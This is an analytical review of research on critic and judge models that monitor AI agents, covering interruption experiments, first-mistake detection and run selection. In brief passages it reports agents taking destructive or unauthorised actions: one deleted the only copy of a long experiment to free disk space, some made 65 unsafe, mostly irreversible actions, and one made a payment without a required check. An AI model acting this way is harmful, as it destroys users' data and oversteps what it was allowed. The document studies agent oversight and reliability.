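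Spending the money on a better actor may be the best option. In Vals AI's runs, Gemini 3 Flash alone solved 75.0% of problems for 28 cents each, about what Qwen3-32B cost with high-level advice from Opus. By September 2026, DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 88.8% for one cent each. Newer models may have seen some of these problems in training, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Anthropic recommends that customers of its adviser tool test the cheaper model alone, the cheaper model with advice, and Opus alone, although it published no scores for Opus alone when it launched the tool.

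### Comparisons that would isolate the capability gap

A fair test would start with one frozen actor and critics from the same family, some weaker than the actor, one equal to it and some stronger. Each critic would also attempt the tasks alone, so that the capability gap is a measured quantity. The test would then need these comparisons:

- The actor revises with no critique, with a generic one and with one written for another task. Researchers subtract the best of these results from every critic's gain.
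- The actor receives the critic's own solution with no comment on its attempt. If this helps as much as the critique does, the strong critic's advantage lies in solving the task.
- Every critic writes under a rule against giving answers or code, and researchers measure copying to see whether the rule held. A second set of runs lifts the rule.
- The actor works alone on the same budget, once with longer reasoning and once with more attempts. Each critic also works alone on that budget.
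- All critics intervene at the same points, and then each at the points that suit it best.

Researchers may not use an answer key to decide which attempts go to the critic, when revision stops or which attempt counts. If strong critics kept their lead under all these controls, it would be good evidence that criticism itself improves with capability. If the lead disappeared once critics could no longer supply solutions, developers could use a weak critic for comments and save the strong model for the problems that the actor can't solve.

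## Whether judging stays easier than doing in long agent tasks

An agent may take a hundred actions to repair a program. Feedback given only at the end comes too late to guide those actions, while giving it earlier requires the critic to judge unfinished work. The generator–verifier gap is the difference in difficulty between producing a single, finished answer and judging it, so it may not carry over to such tasks.

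### What changes over many steps

A critic that comments during a run sees only what has happened so far, so it may be unable to tell whether an agent that opens five irrelevant files is lost or is ruling out explanations one by one. Repeated checks also give it more chances to be wrong. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the checks are independent, ten checks will interrupt about 40% of sound runs at least once. *Learn then Bet* (2026) therefore proposes building false-alarm control into the training of such monitors.

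Mistakes also tend to follow one another. Rahman, Kim and colleagues studied 2,518 runs of agents that repaired software, worked at a computer's command line or analysed biological data (*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, 2026). In the software runs, agents got 3.0% of steps wrong after a correct step and 40.4% after a wrong one. At the command line the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. Part of the difference must come from hard tasks, which produce more mistakes throughout. But even at a constant error rate of 3.0%, an agent would complete 30 steps without a mistake only 40% of the time.

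A critic has to object to an irreversible mistake before the agent makes it, when there is least evidence that it is a mistake. One agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest folder it could find, which held the only copy of a long experiment. The run still counted as solved. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions, three-quarters of them irreversible.

Advice to an agent also changes the steps that follow. A writer can correct one paragraph of an essay and leave the rest alone, but an agent that changes course at step 5 reads different files and gets different results from then on. Unnecessary advice can therefore make an agent fail a task it would otherwise have completed.

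On the other hand, long tasks supply evidence that an essay does not, such as error messages and test results. In Rahman and colleagues' collection, software agents that made a mistake still solved about three-quarters of their tasks, while command-line agents that made one solved under a fifth. The researchers attribute the difference to the richer feedback in software work. In both domains, agents that noticed their mistakes recovered hardly more often than agents that didn't, with rates within two percentage points of each other. This suggests that a critic adds little if it only tells the agent that something is wrong.

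Written rules help when the environment doesn't report an error. *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (Jin, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that made a payment although a required condition was not met. (This Jin is not the first author of *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*.) The payment produced no error message, so feedback from the tools could not help. Instructions that included the missing check raised success on this test by 13 to 15 points. A critic with the rule in its prompt could make the same check. Critique quality can also vary with the task. In *Counsel* (2026), a set of human ratings of critiques, people rated 63% of one Qwen3 judge's critiques as "Spot On" for customer service in an online shop, but only 43% for data-analysis code.

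### Interrupting agents that seem likely to fail

Vasudev and colleagues tested what happens when a small critic acts on its predictions. Their 0.6B critic monitored three agents, Qwen3-8B, GLM-4.7 and MiniMax-M2.1, on three benchmarks. HotPotQA contains questions that require facts from several articles, GAIA contains research tasks that need tools and the web, and ALFWorld simulates household chores in text. The critic was trained on runs from HotPotQA and GAIA but none from ALFWorld.

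When the critic predicted failure, the software either rolled back the latest action or added a warning. The researchers tried each method with the critic's raw probabilities and with calibrated ones, which they had rescaled to correct overconfidence. The table gives success rates in per cent for the best and worst of these four variants:

| Test | Agent | No critic | Best variant | Worst variant |
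|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA, 100 tasks | Qwen3-8B | 57.0 | 54.7 | 49.7 |
| | GLM-4.7 | 70.3 | 70.3 | 66.7 |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0 | 38.5 | 34.7 |
| GAIA, 30 tasks | Qwen3-8B | 18.9 | 14.5 | 8.9 |
| | GLM-4.7 | 34.4 | 31.1 | 23.3 |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7 | 16.7 | 12.2 |
| ALFWorld, 202 tasks | Qwen3-8B | 5.8 | 8.6 | 6.9 |
| | GLM-4.7 | 14.7 | 15.8 | 13.4 |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1 | 16.6 | 15.3 |

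MiniMax lost about 26 points on HotPotQA even with the least harmful variant. By the accounting identity, the interruptions must have ruined at least 40% of its successes, and more if they also rescued some failures. The share of its runs that ended without an answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

One of Qwen3-8B's runs shows how this can happen. The question was which star of *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*, and the agent correctly identified Laurie Metcalf at once. The critic interrupted, so the agent began to search. The critic then interrupted the search, and the agent ran out of steps before giving an answer.

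The only sizable gain was Qwen3-8B's 2.8 points on ALFWorld. Vasudev and colleagues treat it as directional evidence, because the experiment could reliably detect only changes of about 4 points or more.

The standard interruption warned the agent only that its action might lead to failure and that it should reconsider. In a further test on HotPotQA, the agent's own model wrote a short explanation to replace this warning. This raised Qwen3-8B's score from 49.7% to 54.0%, still below its score without a critic, and cut MiniMax's from 36.7% to 24.7%. A more capable critic might have written better explanations, but the test shows that longer feedback can do more damage than a bare warning.

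Vasudev and colleagues conclude that the main problem is how agents absorb corrections, not how well critics predict failure. Their critic ranked runs well, with an AUROC of 0.936, but its 60% threshold flagged far too many good ones. In one set of 100 HotPotQA tasks, it interrupted Qwen3-8B at least three times on 78, although the agent had failed only 42 on its own. The agent could therefore solve at least 36 of those 78 tasks without help.

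The training labels may have added to the problem because they marked every step of a failed run as a failure, including the sound ones. The critic could therefore learn which runs tend to fail without learning which action was the mistake.

### The ALFWorld pilot

Vasudev and colleagues recommend a small trial before anyone deploys such a critic. Their own trial used Qwen3-8B on 50 ALFWorld tasks. The agent failed 89.3% of its runs alone, the recovery rate was about 12% and the disruption rate about 56%. The threshold was therefore

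d / (r + d) = 0.56 / (0.12 + 0.56) ≈ 82%

The agent's failure rate was above this, so the critic should help. The expected gain was

0.893 × 0.12 − 0.107 × 0.56 ≈ 0.047

or 4.7 points. Since the identity is pure arithmetic, this is also the change that the pilot itself observed, and it becomes a prediction only when applied to new tasks. On the full set of 202 tasks, the four variants gained between 1.1 and 2.8 points. The pilot got the direction right and overstated the size.

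The agent failed more often on the full set, at 94.2%. At the pilot's recovery and disruption rates, the critic should have raised the agent's success rate by about 8 points, so at least one of those rates must have been different on the full set. This is unsurprising given how few successes the pilot contained. Its percentages are consistent with 150 runs, three per task, in which the agent alone succeeded 16 times and the critic then turned 9 successes into failures and 16 failures into successes. If each of these 25 changes had been equally likely to help or hurt, at least 16 would have helped about 11% of the time.

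Because chance alone produces disruptions, the 56% disruption rate is also less alarming. If an agent had a 10.7% chance of solving each task, a second run without a critic would fail 89% of the tasks it solved the first time. The apparent threshold would then equal the agent's failure rate. A pilot is informative only to the extent that the threshold and the failure rate differ, and measuring that difference well takes more than 16 successes.

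### Early interruptions and the limits of perfect timing

To find out whether the critic's timing was worth anything, Vasudev and colleagues compared it with simple rules. The table gives Qwen3-8B's success rate on HotPotQA when the software rolled back actions at different moments:

| When the software intervened | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Never | 57.0 |
| At a random 20% of steps | 48.3 |
| At a random 50% of steps | 41.7 |
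| At random, as often as the critic would | 49.0 |
| When the critic put the risk of failure above 60% | 51.0 |
| When the critic put it above 70% | 54.0 |
| Only after step 5 | 53.0 |

Using the critic to time interventions beat random timing at the same intervention rate by only 2 points. The same critic and threshold scored 54.7% in the main experiment, so its real advantage may be closer to 6 points. No schedule did better than leaving the agent alone.

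On HotPotQA, the critic ruined only successes that the agent, left alone, would have reached within its first two steps. The researchers therefore recommend barring the critic from interrupting at the start of a run, which they estimate recovers 2 to 3 points. But on ALFWorld, waiting removed the benefit. When the critic could intervene only late, Qwen3-8B solved 4.3% of tasks with rollback and 5.8% with warnings, compared with 5.8% without the critic.

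A likely reason is that an agent can sometimes answer a HotPotQA question from memory, so an early interruption may come when the agent already has the correct answer. A household chore takes several actions, so an early interruption has no finished work to spoil, and an agent that changes its plan early still has time to carry out the new one.

Vasudev and colleagues also estimated how much perfect judgement could achieve on HotPotQA. The "perfect intervention" column assumes that the software interrupts only the runs that would otherwise fail. The last column assumes that the agent does each task twice and a perfect judge keeps the better run. All figures are percentages of tasks solved:

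| Agent | No critic | Perfect intervention | Perfect choice between two runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.0 | 64.7 | 68.0 |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3 | 75.0 | 77.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0 | 68.0 | 75.0 |

Perfect intervention, which interrupted the three agents only when needed, rescued 18%, 16% and 11% of their failures. A second run rescued more, at 26%, 23% and 31%. The intervention figures are a limit only for rollback with a generic message, and a critic that identifies a real fault could exceed them.

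Choosing between two runs also requires good judgment, and this critic was unreliable. On tasks where only one of two runs had succeeded, its scores picked the right run in 7 of 11 cases for GLM-4.7 and 2 of 8 for Qwen3-8B.

### Finding the first mistake

A critic that knows where a run went wrong can give more useful feedback than "reconsider". Rahman and colleagues measured how well models locate that point. Two people independently looked for the first mistake in each run, and a third settled disagreements. A step counted as a mistake if it committed the agent to a thought or action, was wrong on the evidence available at the time, and led away from any path to a solution.

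The annotators agreed well about whether a run contained a mistake (Cohen's κ, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.77) and where the first one was (0.73). But about 43% of the failed runs had no single decisive mistake, because the failure built up gradually.

Six large models then read 1,423 of the runs from start to finish. The table shows how often each found the exact first mistake in a failed run. For the software runs, it also shows how often the model said that a failed run and a correct run contained a mistake. The last column follows from the published precision and recall. All figures are rounded percentages:

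| Judge | Found it: software | Found it: command line | Found it: science | Failed software runs flagged | Correct software runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 27 | 30 | 58 | 71 | 48 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12 | 32 | 50 | 62 | 34 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7 | 25 | 39 | 32 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 22 | 32 | 63 | 82 | 55 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 18 | 28 | 37 | 66 | 39 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 19 | 23 | 53 | 74 | 55 |

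No judge found the exact step in more than a third of the software or command-line runs, but they often came close. For example, GPT-5.5 was within three steps in 49% of the failed software runs. The judges did better on the science runs, probably because those runs were much shorter.

Rahman and colleagues conclude that it is far easier to tell whether a run failed than where it failed, but their evidence is weaker than it looks. They report F1 scores of up to 88% for command-line runs, but three-quarters of those runs had failed, so a judge that called every run a failure would have scored 86%. On the software runs, the judges' balanced accuracy was only 57% to 64%, compared with 50% for guessing.

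Claude Opus 4.6 solves about three-quarters of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, yet as a judge it missed two-thirds of the failed software runs. The two measurements come from different sets of problems, and the judges could read what had happened but not run any code. Still, the contrast supports the argument in *The Verification Horizon* that, for coding agents, checking work reliably has become harder than doing it.

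Specialised training changed the picture. Rahman and colleagues trained Scout, a judge of 4 billion parameters, on 1,904 labelled runs. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the reasoning for the examples with the correct labels in view, and reinforcement learning then rewarded Scout for matching the labels. For a failed run, most of the reward depended on

(share of correct steps accepted) × (share of wrong steps caught)

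Multiplying the two shares matters because most steps are correct. A judge that approved every step would score 50% if the shares were averaged, but zero when they are multiplied.

Scout located the first mistake more accurately than the much larger general models on 258 runs held out from training. It could also locate mistakes in the science runs, although it hadn't trained on any.

Rahman and colleagues then used Scout to choose among several finished runs of each task. The table compares its choices with those of two larger judges, and with the success rate of single runs by Claude Opus 4.6:

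| How the run was chosen | Terminal-Bench 2.0 (%) | SWE-bench Verified (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Single run by Claude Opus 4.6 | 81.8 | 75.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash as judge | 80.9 | 77.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro as judge | 84.3 | 75.8 |
| Scout as judge | 90.2 | 78.0 |

Terminal-Bench has only 89 command-line tasks, so Scout's lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro is about five tasks. Scout's advantage on SWE-bench Verified is small because single runs by Gemini 3.5 Flash already solved 76.8% of the tasks. On the science tasks, choosing among 16 runs raised success from 50.1% to 53.2%.

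Small judges can thus help far more capable agents. Scout did so by estimating the probability that each finished run was correct, and the software kept the run with the highest probability. Scout never advised an agent, so the gains don't show that knowing where the mistake happened was useful. Rahman and colleagues suggest flagging mistakes during a run, but they did not test this.

### A larger judge of coding runs

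Hu and Chong (2026), in *SWE-CRITIX*, trained a judge of 30 billion parameters to read a complete coding run, explain what happened and say whether the result passes its tests. The runs came from Qwen3-Coder-480B, a model with 16 times as many parameters. GPT-5.5 first compared a successful and a failed run on the same problem and wrote explanations for the judge to imitate. Reinforcement learning then rewarded correct verdicts on a much larger set. The table gives results on 43,445 test runs, with a rule that always answers "pass" for comparison:

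| Judge | Accuracy (%) | Successful runs accepted (%) | Failed runs caught (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B before training | 57 | 85 | 0.3 |
| After imitation | 66 | 67 | 62 |
| After reinforcement learning | 78 | 85 | 64 |
| Always "pass" | 66 | 100 | 0 |

The untrained model almost never recognised a failure. Imitation corrected this, but overall accuracy only matched the fixed rule's. Reinforcement learning improved on that, mostly by restoring the judge's ability to recognise success. The improvement was uneven, and on problems from one of the three sources the final judge was right 62% of the time, while always answering "pass" would have been right 68%.

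Hu and Chong removed all runs longer than 64,000 tokens, so their results don't cover the longest ones. They leave for later work whether the judge can help an agent repair a failed run. The judge rejected 9,426 failed runs and 4,242 successful ones. If the agent tried to fix every rejected run, more runs would succeed overall as long as the share of successful runs it spoiled was less than 2.2 times the share of failed runs it repaired.

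### Why small critics helped some agents and harmed others

Small critics improved coding agents in experiments by Gandhi and colleagues, and customer-service agents in experiments by Jiang and colleagues at Amazon Web Services. These results may differ from those on HotPotQA because the coding agents solved only 3.0% to 21.6% of their problems without a critic, which left few correct solutions for a critic to ruin. An agent that fails 90% of its tasks benefits whenever the recovery rate is more than a ninth of the disruption rate, but for an agent that fails 30%, the recovery rate must be more than 2.3 times the disruption rate.

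The accounting identity offers a way to test this. Suppose that the coding critics had the same recovery and disruption rates as the ALFWorld pilot, 12% and 56%. If a high failure rate were enough to explain their success, these rates should produce gains for all six agents. The table compares the result with the changes that Gandhi and colleagues measured, in percentage points:

| Agent | Failed alone (%) | Change at the pilot's rates | Untrained 4B critic | Trained 4B critic |
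|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 97.0 | +10.0 | +3.8 | +11.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.2 | +6.0 | +1.4 | +5.6 |
| o3-mini | 81.0 | −0.9 | +1.4 | +9.2 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 80.0 | −1.6 | +0.2 | +6.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 79.6 | −1.9 | −3.6 | +14.4 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 78.4 | −2.7 | +8.2 | +14.2 |

The failure rate explains only part of the result. At the pilot's rates, four of the six agents would have done slightly worse, and the trained critic helped most with the two agents that failed least. The trained critic must have rescued more failures than the ALFWorld critic did, ruined fewer successes, or both. The untrained critic also made GPT-OSS-120B worse, even though that agent had a high failure rate.

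Vasudev and colleagues found another case in which a model failed often but intervening did not help. Qwen3-8B failed 90% of the time when it wrote software repairs in a single attempt, without tools. Warnings did not change its success rate, and rollback lowered it by 2.2 points, which is within the noise.

The customer-service results need a different explanation, because Claude failed only 30% of the shop runs. A 32B critic raised its success by 7.0 points, whereas MiniMax failed 36% of the HotPotQA tasks and lost about 26 points. Because the failure rates are similar, the opposite results must come from the recovery and disruption rates. Even if the shop critic ruined no successful runs, it must have rescued at least 23% of the failures, assuming the measured gain is not largely due to chance.

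Timing may be one reason for the better rates in the successful experiments. Gandhi and colleagues let the agent take its first five or ten steps exactly as it had without a critic, so the critic could not interrupt early. Waiting does little harm in work of this kind, since the median first mistake in Rahman and colleagues' failed software runs came at about step 14. The customer-service critic gave feedback only before the agent changed a record, when a mistake would have consequences and the relevant rule was in the prompt.

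The other feature is content. Both critics said what was wrong, while the HotPotQA agents usually learned only that they might fail.

All of this is inference, because the experiments differ in their actors, critics, tasks and prompts, and nobody has varied timing, content and failure rate one at a time. A direct test would give the HotPotQA agents a critic that comments only once there is a claim to check, and then cites evidence against it.

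*Opera* (Mei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to such a test, with coding agents that mostly succeed. Its critic, GPT-5.6 Sol, reviews a run every few turns and after events such as a repeated command or a claim that the work is finished. At each review it either gives no feedback or raises one issue, with evidence and a way to tell when the issue is resolved. Qwen3.8-27B solved 65.9% of 89 command-line tasks alone and 73.8% with this critic. On 100 software tasks its score rose from 75.3% to 79.3%, though that difference is within the variation between runs.

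Agents with high success rates can therefore benefit from interruptions. To produce the command-line gain, the recovery rate must have been at least about twice the disruption rate. The result doesn't extend to small critics, because GPT-5.6 Sol is probably far more capable than the agent it advised. But when two of the agents served as their own critics on harder software tasks, each gained 6.2 points, so some of the benefit came from the system's review process, although that comparison did not control for the extra computation.

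### From better judgement to better work

The generator–verifier gap measures how good a judge is. For a critic that speaks during a run, the recovery rate depends on more than that:

r = (share of failures flagged in time) × (share of those flags with usable advice) × (share of that advice that the agent carries through to success)

Suppose a critic has a detection rate of 60%, and its other two rates are 50% and 40%. Its recovery rate is the product of the three, 12%. Increasing detection to 90% brings recovery to only 18%, and the critic will still do harm if it also raises enough false alarms.

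Jin, Du and colleagues measured where such chains break when an agent built on Qwen3.5-9B receives error messages from its tools. On one set of programming problems, the agent saw an error in 70% to 76% of runs but repaired at most 2% of them, because the messages reported failure without pointing to a fix. On spreadsheet tasks, where the messages gave usable advice, it repaired about two-thirds of the errors that it responded to. Only about a fifth of those runs ended with a correct workbook, since repairing one cell rarely corrects the whole sheet.

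Critics also raise false alarms, which screening can reduce. In Mei and colleagues' system, a separate call to the critic model checks whether the evidence supports an objection before the agent sees it, and another check determines when the issue is closed. Without these checks, the gain on command-line tasks fell from 7.9 points to 2.6. In *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026), teacher models interrupted student models while they reasoned. The interruptions turned 5.4% of answers from right to wrong, compared with 1.2% when the teacher could see the full reasoning and knew whether the answer was correct.

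Using a more capable actor doesn't solve this problem by itself. Mei and colleagues found that after a critique, stronger agents turned more of their failures into successes but also failed more tasks that they would otherwise have solved. This is probably because they acted on feedback more readily, whether or not it was right.

Choosing among finished runs avoids these losses, because nobody has to explain the fault and no agent has to act on the advice. A small advantage in judging can then raise the success rate directly, as Scout's did. But the method only works for tasks that an agent can repeat from the same starting point without lasting effects. It suits program repair, where a developer can run five attempts in separate copies and discard four, but not customer service, where a company can't hold the same conversation with a customer five times.
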